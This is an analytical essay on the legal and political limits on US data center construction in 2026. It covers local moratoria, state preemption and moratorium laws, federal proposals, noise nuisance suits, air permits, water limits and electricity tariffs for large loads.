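Two companies publish totals of the projects that local opposition has disrupted. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) put the figure for the next three months at 45 projects worth $68 billion. Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its detailed reports. Its free summary for the first quarter does not explain how it values projects or decides which ones count as delayed.

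Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, uses a narrower measure, counting projects that stopped because of community opposition. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) breaks these down into seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers.

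| Tally | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | $4 billion |

The drop from 45 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition faded over the summer, since Relae leaves out delays.

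Both companies probably overstate how much construction the opposition has prevented. Their dollar figures are for planned investments, which a developer can announce long before it is ready to build. A delayed project may still be built, and a refused one may be built elsewhere. If a company proposes the same $4 billion campus in three counties and two refuse it, a tally could include $8 billion of blocked projects even though the company builds the campus in the third county.

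Data Center Watch also found that the projects disrupted in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large developments it began tracking then. That share probably overstates how often local opponents stop or slow data centers, because researchers looking for opposition are likely to notice contested projects first and may miss projects that friendly counties approve quietly.

Local opposition has stopped many data centers, but total construction is still growing. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* says the reports of cancellations and moratoria are real but "not the whole story". *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that investment kept rising through the second quarter's disruptions.

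Data Center Watch identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states, all but Hawaii. A petition against one Tennessee project drew more than 500,000 signatures on Change.org in the second quarter. Most signers can't have lived near the site, so some of the opposition now comes from people who wouldn't be exposed to its noise.

### What a pause does

A moratorium stops a local government from accepting or approving applications for a set period while officials write rules. In Memphis, Tennessee, the city council argued mainly about how long the moratorium should last.

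The city's draft ordinance cited the unusually high demands that large data centers can place on the electricity supply and the many backup generators, substations, batteries, cooling equipment and water they may need. It also listed possible effects on wastewater, stormwater, emergency services, traffic, lighting, vibration, noise and air quality. An 18-month moratorium failed when the council split 6 to 6. On October 20, 2026, the council passed a 135-day pause by 7 to 5. If the pause began on the day of the vote, it will end in early March 2027. The council met on November 9 to discuss permanent rules but took no votes.

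A judge applying rational basis review would very likely accept any one of the harms on the Memphis list as a reason for a pause. They all concern the building and its utilities, which zoning exists to regulate. Some activists oppose local data centers because they object to AI itself, but that motive is almost absent from state bills, according to *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026). Leaving it out is legally prudent, since a city that refused a data center because residents objected to AI would have trouble explaining how the refusal protected anyone's health, safety or welfare.

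Montgomery County, Maryland, had already passed a moratorium as long as the one Memphis rejected. A short moratorium costs developers less, but it may end before the new rules are ready. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August 2026. With about a month left, its council debated new zoning rules for more than three hours and sent part of the package back to the planning commission.

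Officials who need more time can extend a moratorium. On November 9 the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to continue its moratorium until June 30, 2027. Until then the city will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for new or expanded data centers. Developers can fairly complain that a pause becomes a ban if a council keeps renewing it. Montana law addresses this by limiting interim zoning to one year plus one extension.

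Boise, Idaho, had no applications for very large data centers when Mayor Lauren McLean proposed a moratorium on November 6. The council approved it four days later, with immediate effect. McLean said she was acting because Idaho had no statewide moratorium. Acting early has a practical advantage because, in many states, a developer who has applied for a permit or started building can insist that officials apply the old rules. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, reported that governments from Alaska to Florida were increasingly acting before any specific project arrived.

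Other places have made permanent changes. Woodford County became the first county in Kentucky to ban data centers permanently, and Prince William County, Virginia, moved to end by-right development, under which a project that fits the zoning needs no special approval. Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*, reported both in the same September week, along with new moratoria in eight other places. In January, Kansas City's council had taken the milder step of adding zoning restrictions (Britschgi, 2026, *The Great Zoning Crackdown on Data Centers*). Ending by-right development seems to me the most defensible of these measures, because it gives neighbors a hearing on each project without deciding in advance that every project is bad.

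### State legislatures lose enthusiasm

In 2025 state legislators were still competing to attract data centers. That summer Bernard, who tracks bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, reviewed 308 bills from the previous few years and found that about 98 (32%) proposed new or larger incentives. Of the 473 bills he reviewed from the 2026 legislatures, about 54 (11%) did, and almost 90% tried to address or investigate the problems data centers cause.

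The share of bills about incentives fell partly because the number of bills on other subjects doubled, from about 210 to about 419. If legislators had introduced 98 incentive bills again, the share would still have fallen to 19%. The incentives already in law mostly remain. According to the North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a staff memorandum from July, at least 38 states offer tax breaks specifically for data centers, and lawmakers in at least 28 states had proposed changing theirs.

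By the end of July, 47 of the 473 measures had passed. Sixteen put new regulations on data centers, nine reduced incentives, and twelve required studies or data collection. The only two that increased incentives had passed in April 2025.

Legislators in 15 states introduced bills for a statewide moratorium in the 2025–26 sessions. By July the bills had failed in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted one project meant to help a town that had lost its mill.

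New York's legislature followed on June 4, 2026, by passing a one-year halt on state permits for data centers with a peak demand above 20 megawatts. During that year the state's environmental agency would study data centers' effects on energy, water, land and disadvantaged communities. Developers would also have to disclose their expected power and water use and hold a public hearing in the host community, with 30 days' notice.

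On July 14, before the bill reached her desk, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which paused data centers above 50 megawatts for a year while agencies write long-term rules (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) called it the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers, very large facilities that house thousands of servers. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) estimated the value of the halted development at $10 billion.

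On September 2 the legislature's bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision, according to Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. The bill would cover a 30-megawatt data center, which the executive order does not, and it would be harder to undo, because a governor can withdraw an executive order alone but needs the legislature to repeal a statute.

Like a right-to-farm law, a statewide moratorium overrides local governments, but it prevents them from allowing an industry rather than from restricting it. A New York town that wants the tax revenue from a large data center can't have one for now, even if its residents support it. People who defend these pauses as a matter of local control have to explain why that town shouldn't get to decide.

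### Laws that override a local refusal, and laws that protect it

West Virginia has gone furthest in overriding local governments. Its law forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). The legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks as reasons for the law, which is at least as broad as Missouri's ban on county farm rules that are "in addition to" the state's.

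The Regulatory Review says that several states have limited local power over data centers, and that some have ordered local governments to process permits faster or have narrowed the grounds for rejecting them. The North Dakota memorandum, written the same month, found that most proposals on siting would preserve or expand local authority. These findings are compatible, since a few states can pass strong limits on local power while most bills elsewhere would preserve or expand it. The override laws are far less common than the 31 right-to-farm laws that displace local rules.

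Florida's 2026 law lets communities set stricter standards for large data centers or reject them altogether. South Dakota's law also bars the state from preempting or limiting local data center ordinances. Like Montana's right to compute, however, this protection is an ordinary statute that a later legislature can override.

| State | Measure | What it means for a county or city | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
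| West Virginia | Bars local limits on creating data centers | It can't refuse one | Law |
| Montana | Requires a compelling interest for limits on computing | It may have to justify a refusal in court | Law since April 2025 |
| Florida | Preserves local zoning power | It can refuse, or set stricter standards | Law since 2026 |
| South Dakota | Bars the state from limiting local power | It can refuse | Law since 2026 |
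| New York | Pauses data centers above 50 megawatts | It can't approve a large one for a year | Executive order, July 2026 |
| Maine | Statewide moratorium | It could not have approved one during the pause | Vetoed, April 2026 |

The next test of a local ban may come in Texas. In June 2026 San Marcos became the first city in the state to ban data centers, by making them ineligible under its zoning code. Residents feared that data centers would drain the city's water and energy. State Senator Paul Bettencourt promised a legal challenge (Hallas 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). When voters in Denton banned hydraulic fracturing in 2014, the state overrode them within about six months. But Governor Greg Abbott, who signed that override, has since ordered the state's utility regulator to make sure data centers don't raise household electricity costs,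 so his support for the industry is no longer unconditional. Legislators who vote to override San Marcos would also have to defend that vote to constituents who worry about their own bills.

Some legislatures have tried to improve how developers and communities negotiate, without deciding which side prevails. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can keep residents from learning about a project until late in the process. Delaware's legislature passed a ban on such agreements for large data centers in June 2026 and sent it to the governor. Bills against them stalled or failed in nine other states. Nebraska now requires a data center's owner to sign a community benefit agreement, a binding contract with the affected communities. Michigan bills would forbid local permits until the developer had signed one. Hog companies in Iowa never had to negotiate for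 local consent in this way because counties could not withhold it.

### What Washington has tried

Congress came closest to overriding local governments in 2025. The House version of that year's budget bill would have preempted state and local AI rules for ten years. Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, says the bill included language that would probably have applied only to AI data centers. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that the bill would take away states' authority over the permitting, construction and operation of data centers. The preemption provision did not become law.

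President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on July 23, 2025, that calls for faster federal permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (The White House, 2025). The order helps developers that need federal approval, but it does nothing for one that a county board has turned down, because zoning approval is not a federal permit.

A second order, in December 2025, said that a draft federal law preempting state AI laws should exempt state laws on data centers. But according to the Center for American Progress, the order also directs federal agencies to find funds they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", without exempting data center laws. A state that adopted a moratorium could therefore worry about losing federal grants, although a limit on construction is not obviously an AI law.

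Trump has mostly used persuasion. In July he said Hochul opposed data centers for political reasons (Combs 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). In August he promoted the jobs and tax revenue while governors moved to limit new projects (St. George 2026, *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing*). On August 31 he posted that communities that reject data centers would "end up being backwards and poor." The ballot results two months later suggest that he persuaded few people.

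Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez instead want to halt data center construction nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections. Memphis paused data centers to study generators and noise, but their AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders proposed on March 25, 2026, would use construction as leverage over what AI companies do with their computers. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports the idea and says more than two hundred environmental groups have called for a national moratorium. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that such policies could also set back cloud computing and quantum computing. The objection is fair because the bill would stop every large server hall, including those unrelated to AI.

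For most of 2026 the bill had little chance. On July 1 the House was not considering a moratorium, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reported that four weeks later Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened a nationwide moratorium if his party won the House and the industry did not accept guardrails.

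Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (News From The States, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The next day, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was still firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026). Guthrie will lose the chair, probably to Pallone, but Trump can veto a moratorium, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

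The election also made a federal override of county zoning much less likely, since Democratic leaders who want a moratorium have no reason to pass an override. Congress will most likely enact neither, and counties and states will keep their current powers. The parties do agree on electricity. The House has overwhelmingly passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centers for the power they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

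### Why preemption worked for housing

Supporters of new housing have spent years moving decisions from towns to state governments, a strategy Britschgi considers relatively successful. New apartments bring construction, traffic and parking problems to a town's residents, while the lower rents help people across the region, many of whom can't vote in that town. State legislators answer to both groups and care more about growth than local officials do. State laws have therefore made it easier to build backyard cottages, apartments on commercial land, and mixed-use buildings in places that had resisted them.

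Britschgi argues that the same transfer of decisions to the state will not rescue data centers, because state politicians have turned against them too. Governors who once courted the industry now issue orders restricting it. In 2026, state officials were often no friendlier to developers than county boards were.

The benefits of housing are also more local than those of data centers. People can't rent an apartment in a city that bans them, but residents of a county that bans data centers can still use the same chatbots and websites. A state that refuses data centers loses construction jobs and tax revenue but keeps its access to computing, so its legislators have less reason to overrule a reluctant county.

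Data centers can also affect people over a wider area than hog barns do. A hog barn smells for a few miles, and most voters in Iowa or Missouri never lived near one, so their legislators could strip counties of power without angering many people. A data center's noise is just as local, but its demand for electricity can raise bills for customers far away, so even legislators from districts without data centers hear complaints. I think this explains more of the difference than the moral panic Britschgi describes, and higher bills may outlast a panic.

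### Why companies may build anyway

A data center company needs only enough states to agree, not all of them, as the title of Britschgi's article, *Federalism Will Save the Data Centers*, suggests. In the spring of 2026, the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a data center on 40,000 acres, more than twice the size of Manhattan, citing its economic and national security benefits. One approval on that scale could make up for many refusals elsewhere.

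Competition between states also helps the companies. If New York's order halts $10 billion of construction, some of that money will probably go to other states, most of which offer tax breaks to attract it. A legislator who thinks a moratorium will only move the jobs across the border has good reason to vote against it. This concern presumably contributed to the trouble in Maine, where the governor wanted to save a single project. The argument gets weaker as more states impose limits, since land with enough power and willing officials becomes harder to find.

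Supporters also appeal to national security. The Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* accepts that large users should pay their way, but warns that if exaggerated fears stop construction, Americans will lose jobs, tax revenue and strategic advantages to wherever the infrastructure goes. This is a serious argument against a national moratorium but a poor one for overriding a particular county, because the country's security doesn't depend on whether a company builds in Woodford County or Box Elder County.

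Developers can also sue. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers*, a legal overview, predicts challenges under the takings clause, the First Amendment and several federal statutes, including the Telecommunications Act, with widely varying chances of success. The Telecommunications Act looks like a weak basis for overturning an ordinary zoning decision about a data center, because its siting rule was written for cell towers. A takings claim against a pause would also be hard to win, since the landowner can still use the land for other things.

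A local moratorium therefore protects residents where they live, but does much less to limit how many data centers companies build in total. It also helps only residents whose officials share their objections. Box Elder County's commissioners, for example, voted for the project despite local protests.

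## Nuisance suits, permits and electricity rates as limits on data centers

When a county approves a data center, or state law stops it from refusing one, neighbors can still sue over the noise, challenge the air permit, or press state officials to limit the site's water use and make the company pay for its own power equipment. In 2026 these actions raised companies' costs and changed some of their plans, but most of the lawsuits do not ask a court to close an operating data center.

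### The lawsuits

Pew Research Center estimates that 42% of US adults live within five miles of an operating or planned data center (Fearn, 2026, *Data Center Noise Is Keeping Neighbors Up — and Fueling Lawsuits*). The people suing usually live much closer. Montana's right-to-compute act does not limit private nuisance suits, and no court has yet had to consider an immunity for data centers like the one farms have.

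*Data Centers in Court*, a July 2026 survey by the law firm WilmerHale, describes most of the suits in the table. Tom's Hardware reported the Wisconsin suit against Microsoft in *Wisconsin residents file class-action lawsuit*, and Lieff Cabraser, a firm representing the plaintiffs, announced the Memphis suit.

| Site | Filed | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine, Granbury, Texas | October 2024 and May 2026 | Fan noise, vibration, lost sleep |
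| Cryptocurrency mine, North Tonawanda, New York | April 2026 | Noise, vibration |
| DataOne, Vineland, New Jersey | May 2026 | Constant hum |
| Alliance Cloud Services, Dowagiac, Michigan | May 2026 | Noise from cooling systems and generators |
| xAI's gas turbines, Southaven, Mississippi | June 2026 | Squealing, roaring, low rumbling |
| Microsoft, near Sturtevant, Wisconsin | By September 2026 | Low hum, construction noise, bright light |
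| xAI, Memphis, Tennessee | September 2026 | Noise, dust, ash, lower property values |

EconoTimes' *Families Sue Microsoft Over Alleged Noise at New Jersey Data Center* (2026) reported that another complaint over the Vineland site names Microsoft and describes 62 gas generators. In Virginia, a marine business says an Amazon data center has turned its water brown and constantly flashes blue light, according to Business Law Today's *Emerging Data Center Litigation*.

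The Granbury dispute has lasted longest. MARA Holdings' bitcoin mine opened in 2022 beside a gas plant and uses industrial fans to cool about 60,000 computers. County officials prosecuted the site's manager over the noise and lost. Residents then tried to form a city so that they could regulate the mine, but 62% of the 138 people who voted rejected the idea, The Texas Tribune reported. The residents still have a lawsuit, which the judge refused to dismiss. In *Granbury Residents Demand Answers from MARA's Bitcoin Mine*, Earthjustice, which represents them, says they suffer from migraines, dizziness and ringing in the ears. They asked the court to make MARA hand over its noise data and a list of its equipment, and they want an injunction requiring the company to make the mine much quieter.

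As of July 2026, WilmerHale had found no noise suit against a data center that had reached summary judgment or trial. Companies had settled other kinds of claims. Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million over nitrate in an Oregon community's drinking water but denied contributing to the contamination, and the operator of a Tennessee site negotiated its shutdown. The Oregon case concerned polluted groundwater, so it is a poor guide to what a jury would award for noise.

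How much nuisance suits limit data centers depends largely on whether judges allow class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many. The proposed class in Southaven has more than 10,000 members. If each had a claim worth $5,000, the class could seek more than $50 million and use one acoustics expert for everyone. A lawyer working for a third of a single $5,000 claim would earn about $1,700 and couldn't afford the expert. Companies can oppose a class by arguing that each family's case is different because noise varies with distance, terrain and the house. This is a reasonable argument about a family a mile away and a family across the road, though a judge could divide the class by distance.

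A company can also point to the data center's usefulness and its compliance with permits and noise limits, but neither bars the suit.

### Why a hum is hard to prove

Fearn reports that neighbors more than a mile from the Southaven turbines complain of a low rumble, although xAI spent over $20 million on a wall, an earthen barrier and trees. According to *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026), residents near Microsoft's Wisconsin site describe a low hum that is hard to measure. Such complaints may well be accurate even where noise readings look acceptable, because the usual way of measuring noise gives less weight to low frequencies.

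Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), a scale that accounts for the human ear's lower sensitivity to deep sounds. An A-weighted meter makes no adjustment at 1,000 hertz, about the pitch of an electronic beep, but subtracts about 26 decibels at 63 hertz, a deep hum. A steady 75-decibel hum at 63 hertz therefore registers as about 49 dBA. A C-weighted meter, which subtracts very little at low frequencies, would show about 74.

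Dowagiac limits industrial noise to 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, according to HotHardware's *Unbearable 24/7 Data Center Noise Sparks Lawsuit From Furious Residents*. If the city measures in dBA, which gives less weight to low frequencies, the 75-decibel hum would be 6 decibels under the night limit. But residents there describe a high-pitched whine, which a dBA limit catches much better. City inspectors have fined the site, and its owner is contesting the fines.

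Distance makes the problem worse because, over a mile, air can absorb tens of decibels from a high whine but less than one from a deep hum. Walls and closed windows also stop high notes better than low ones, so a family may hear mainly the hum in the bedroom. Sound barriers are also less effective against low notes. A 63-hertz sound wave is about 18 feet long and bends over a wall of ordinary height, which may be why xAI's barriers haven't satisfied people a mile away.

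Counties can also underestimate a project's noise by considering only one machine. Duquesne University School of Law's *When the Hum Never Stops* cites up to 85 dBA for a cooling tower and 85 to 100 dBA for a rooftop air handler. Doubling the number of identical machines adds 3 decibels, so 62 generators like those in the Vineland complaint would together be about 18 decibels louder than one.

A better ordinance would set a separate limit for low frequencies, lower it at night, and compare the data center's noise with the background level from before construction. That level is hard to measure afterward, because a company won't switch off a data center for a test. WilmerHale advises developers to commission sound studies before and after they build. A county could require the first study as a condition of the building permit, if the state still lets it set conditions.

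Plaintiffs can win a nuisance suit without showing that a noise exceeds a decibel limit. A jury can find that a 49-dBA hum keeps a reasonable person awake every night. But because people differ a good deal in how well they hear low notes, the company can argue that the plaintiffs are unusually sensitive, which would defeat the claim if proved. In the North Carolina hog trial, the judge excluded a company's odor study partly because the state had no numerical standard for odor. Noise does have numerical standards, so a data center that meets a badly designed limit can show the jury that it obeyed the law. Neighbors may therefore be worse off in court with a weak ordinance than with none.

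### Air permits and the Southaven turbines

Some data center companies generate their own electricity because the grid can't supply enough soon enough. Under the Clean Air Act, a company generally needs a state permit before it starts building a large new source of air pollution. Regulators use the permit to set emission limits and require pollution controls. Vehicles and other mobile engines don't need one, because separate federal standards apply to them.

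In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began installing trailer-mounted gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis. That July, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permit because they were mobile and each would stay for less than 12 months. By April 2026 there were at least 27, able to generate 495 megawatts, according to a lawsuit by the NAACP, the civil rights organization. The NAACP estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. It has asked the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

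In July 2026 the Justice Department sided with xAI and moved to join the case and have it dismissed, citing among other things the plant's importance to AI and national security. The court refused on October 19. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown ruled that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court. She also rejected the argument that citizen suits, in which private groups enforce the act, are unconstitutional.

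Less than two weeks later, Mississippi's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the same site (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). SpaceX now owns xAI. The NAACP may therefore win penalties for the months without a permit while the company runs a permitted plant. A single violation lasting 100 days would cost at most $12.4 million, less than the company spent on its sound barriers. The total could be higher if the court counted each turbine as a separate violation.

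A permit requirement can stop a project outright, but only if the regulator chooses to use it that way or a court forces the regulator to. Mississippi's regulator had little interest in fighting the project. Memphis residents had no vote in the state making the decision, and the Memphis city council's pause on new data centers doesn't apply to a power plant in Mississippi.

### Cooling water

Idaho's *Limitations on consumptive use* (2026), passed as House Bill 895, bars data centers that begin construction on or after July 1, 2026 from consuming water for cooling unless a city or public water district supplies it.

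Representative Britt Raybould, a sponsor, told a Senate committee how much water different cooling systems use, according to the committee's *Minutes* (2026). A large data center that cools its machines by evaporating water can use up to 100 million gallons a year. A hybrid system uses 40 to 60 percent as much. A closed loop, which recirculates the same water, needs about 100,000 gallons a year to replace losses.

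The exception for public water systems could undo much of the rule's effect. In 2025 Google's data centers consumed about 550 million gallons at The Dalles, Oregon, nearly 40% of the city's total, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* (2026). An Idaho city could agree to a similar sale. The exception does give the city a say, since the company must get its water from the city, and it protects farmers and households that depend on their own wells. Idaho Conservation League's *HB 895* (2026) supports the law but notes that it sets no conservation standard.

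Oklahoma's Senate Bill 259 classifies the use of groundwater for traditional evaporative cooling at data centers as waste, according to the Western States Water Council's *Data Centers Topical Report* (2026). The bill effectively requires a closed-loop system or another that uses as little water.

Neither state's rule stops a company that can afford different equipment, but closed-loop systems usually need more electricity and often more fans. A law that protects the neighbors' wells could therefore make the noise worse unless someone regulates it too.

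### Who pays for the substation

Before a large data center can open, the local utility may have to build new power lines, a substation to convert high-voltage power for local use, and perhaps a share of a power plant. Utilities normally recover such costs from customers over decades, so if the data center closes early, some of the cost is still unpaid. A large-load tariff, a set of special electricity terms for very big customers, establishes in advance that other customers won't have to cover the remainder.

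Suppose a utility spends $60 million on a substation for a 100-megawatt data center and plans to recover the money from the data center at $2 million a year for 30 years (ignoring interest). The data center shuts after five years, having paid $10 million. The utility asks the state to let it collect the remaining $50 million from its 200,000 other customers, or $250 each.

With a large-load tariff, it would go like this:

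1. The company pays for a study of what the utility must build.
2. It signs a long contract that includes a charge for the substation whether or not it uses the power.
3. It provides security, such as a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the company doesn't.
4. If it leaves, the utility collects the unpaid cost from the company or the bank.

The size of the security matters most when the customer is a subsidiary with few assets of its own. In the table, the company goes bankrupt after year five.

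| Security | Company and bank pay | Other customers pay | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $50 million | $250 |
| $30 million | $40 million | $20 million | $100 |
| $50 million | $60 million | $0 | $0 |

Regulators could make the utility's shareholders absorb some of the loss, and a new customer might take over the substation. A power plant is a harder case because it costs far more and serves all the utility's customers, so the utility and the data center can argue for years about who should pay for it.

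The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 911* (2026) applies to customers that add at least 50 megawatts within five years under contracts signed on or after July 1, 2026. Under a "no harm test", the utility must show the state's utilities commission how the new customer will affect everyone else's rates. The new customer must pay its full cost of service, including its share of power plants, lines and substations that the utility would not otherwise have needed. It must also post security against stranded costs, in an amount the commission approves. A company can't avoid these rules by splitting its load between several connections. If the utility proves that the contract meets these conditions, the commission must approve it and can't reject it out of general opposition to data centers.

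Nebraska's utilities are publicly owned, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1010* (2026), which the governor approved on April 14, requires them to set standards for customers above 20 megawatts. The study fee is $1,000 per megawatt, with a minimum of $50,000, so a 100-megawatt customer would pay $100,000. Customers must also disclose whether they are asking for power elsewhere for essentially the same project, since a utility could otherwise build for a data center that ends up in another state. In an emergency, the utility can make large customers cut their use or run their own backup generators. The generators would protect everyone's supply but would expose neighbors to more noise and exhaust.

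### Early results in Oregon

The earliest results come from Oregon's House Bill 3546 of 2025, known as the POWER Act, which required regulators to put data centers in their own customer class and charge them what they cost to serve. Before the change, data centers served by Portland General Electric paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and households close to 20, according to a watchdog group cited in *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026). That gap does not prove a subsidy, because a customer that takes a huge, steady supply at high voltage costs less to serve per kilowatt-hour than a house.

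On July 8, 2026, data centers' rates rose by an average of 29% and households' fell by 1.3%, saving a typical household $1.91 a month, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* (2026). A 29% increase on the old price would bring data centers to a little over 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, still about half what households pay.

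Households save only about $23 a year. The act's larger purpose is to prevent future increases, and a few months of new rates aren't enough to judge whether it will. The commission's *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure to Protect Customers* (2026) describes the rules meant to do this. Data centers owe charges if they don't use what the utility built for them. Those with 100 megawatts or more of allocated capacity also pay a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which funds programs to offset households' costs. A data center drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $8.8 million in surcharges.

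For a company spending more than a billion dollars on a campus, these are ordinary business costs. But an Oregon rule bars large customers from taking electric service until enough clean energy is available to supply them, which could delay a project for years in a region short of clean power.

### Tax breaks, disclosure and benefit agreements

Most states offer data centers tax breaks, which a legislature can withdraw without restricting anyone. Idaho's legislators have so far been more willing to limit water use than to cut these tax breaks. Two bills to narrow the state's incentives failed in 2026. One would have limited the sales tax exemption for new sites to server equipment (Idaho Conservation League, *HB 897*, 2026). At a 6% sales tax, a company buying $1 billion of servers would still have saved $60 million, so the bill would have left much of the subsidy in place. The other would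 have ended the exemptions in July 2036 unless lawmakers renewed them (Idaho Conservation League, *HB 609*, 2026).

Withdrawing a tax break can push a data center to a state that still offers one, though a site with cheap land and available power may attract the project anyway.

Disclosure rules give residents information they need to contest a data center, though they don't limit what a company builds. Nebraska now requires owners of data centers with a peak demand of 10 megawatts or more to report their electricity and water use and their tax breaks every year. Utah requires developers to estimate their water use. Elsewhere people have had to sue for information. Business Law Today reports a suit in Wisconsin over regulators' refusal to release the expected electrical load of Meta's AI campus. In Missouri, residents allege that city officials held private briefings, then released a 29-page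 development agreement on a Friday for a vote the following Monday.

A data center can lose its approval if officials skip a required notice. In Prince William County, Virginia, a trial court found that the county had not given proper public notice before rezoning roughly 2,000 acres for data centers, WilmerHale reports. The case is on appeal. The county could presumably give proper notice and vote again, but by then the board might have new members or a different view, as happened to many boards in 2026.

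Nebraska also makes the owner of a data center pay to dismantle it when it closes. The same statute requires a community benefit agreement but doesn't list what one must contain, define which communities count as affected, or set out what happens if negotiations deadlock. A company might satisfy it with a small donation to the fire department, though a town with a good lawyer might get a low-frequency noise limit, a fund for wells that run dry, and a right to inspect the generators. A signed agreement has an advantage over an ordinance because it doesn't automatically lapse if the legislature later takes away the county's zoning power.

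### What a right-to-compute act would reach

Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon have no right-to-compute act. One like Montana's would affect some of these tools much more than others.

| Tool | Who holds it | Can it stop a project? | Would an act like Montana's apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance suit | Neighbors | Rarely, by injunction | Probably not |
| Local noise limit | City or county | Only if the company can't meet it | Yes, with an exception for nuisances |
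| Air permit | State regulators; citizens can sue | Yes | Not to federal requirements |
| Cooling-water limit | Legislature, water agency | Only if no other cooling or supply is available | Not to a later statute; probably to agency rules |
| Large-load tariff | Utility regulators or public utilities | Rarely | Probably not to prices |
| Withdrawal of tax breaks | Legislature | No, but it may move elsewhere | No |
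| Disclosure and notice rules | Legislature, local government | Only if officials break them | Possibly to local rules |
| Benefit agreement | Affected community | Perhaps, if the law makes it a condition | Yes, if a county requires it |

A right-to-compute statute can't stop a later legislature from passing a water limit or a tariff law, and no state can excuse a company from the federal Clean Air Act. The statute would matter more for the agencies that write the detailed rules. If a state's air regulator set a stricter limit on turbines than federal law required, a company could argue that a turbine powering servers is infrastructure for computing and that the regulator must prove a compelling interest. The regulator would answer that it was restricting exhaust, regardless of how the electricity was used.

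Electricity rates are safer from challenge under right-to-compute acts. A commission that charges a data center for the substation that serves it isn't stopping it from computing, and Montana's act doesn't list fees among the restrictions it covers. An order to cut power in an emergency restricts computing more directly, but keeping power on for other customers would almost certainly count as a compelling interest. Letting the company run its own generators instead, as Nebraska does, would help show that the order was narrowly tailored.

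Local governments would have the most trouble. Montana's act uses the word "condition", so a county that made a benefit agreement a condition of its building permit might have to justify each demand. A limit on low-frequency noise would fit the act's exception for nuisances, but the county would probably have to pay for an acoustic study to show that the limit was narrow, before the company's lawyers asked for one.
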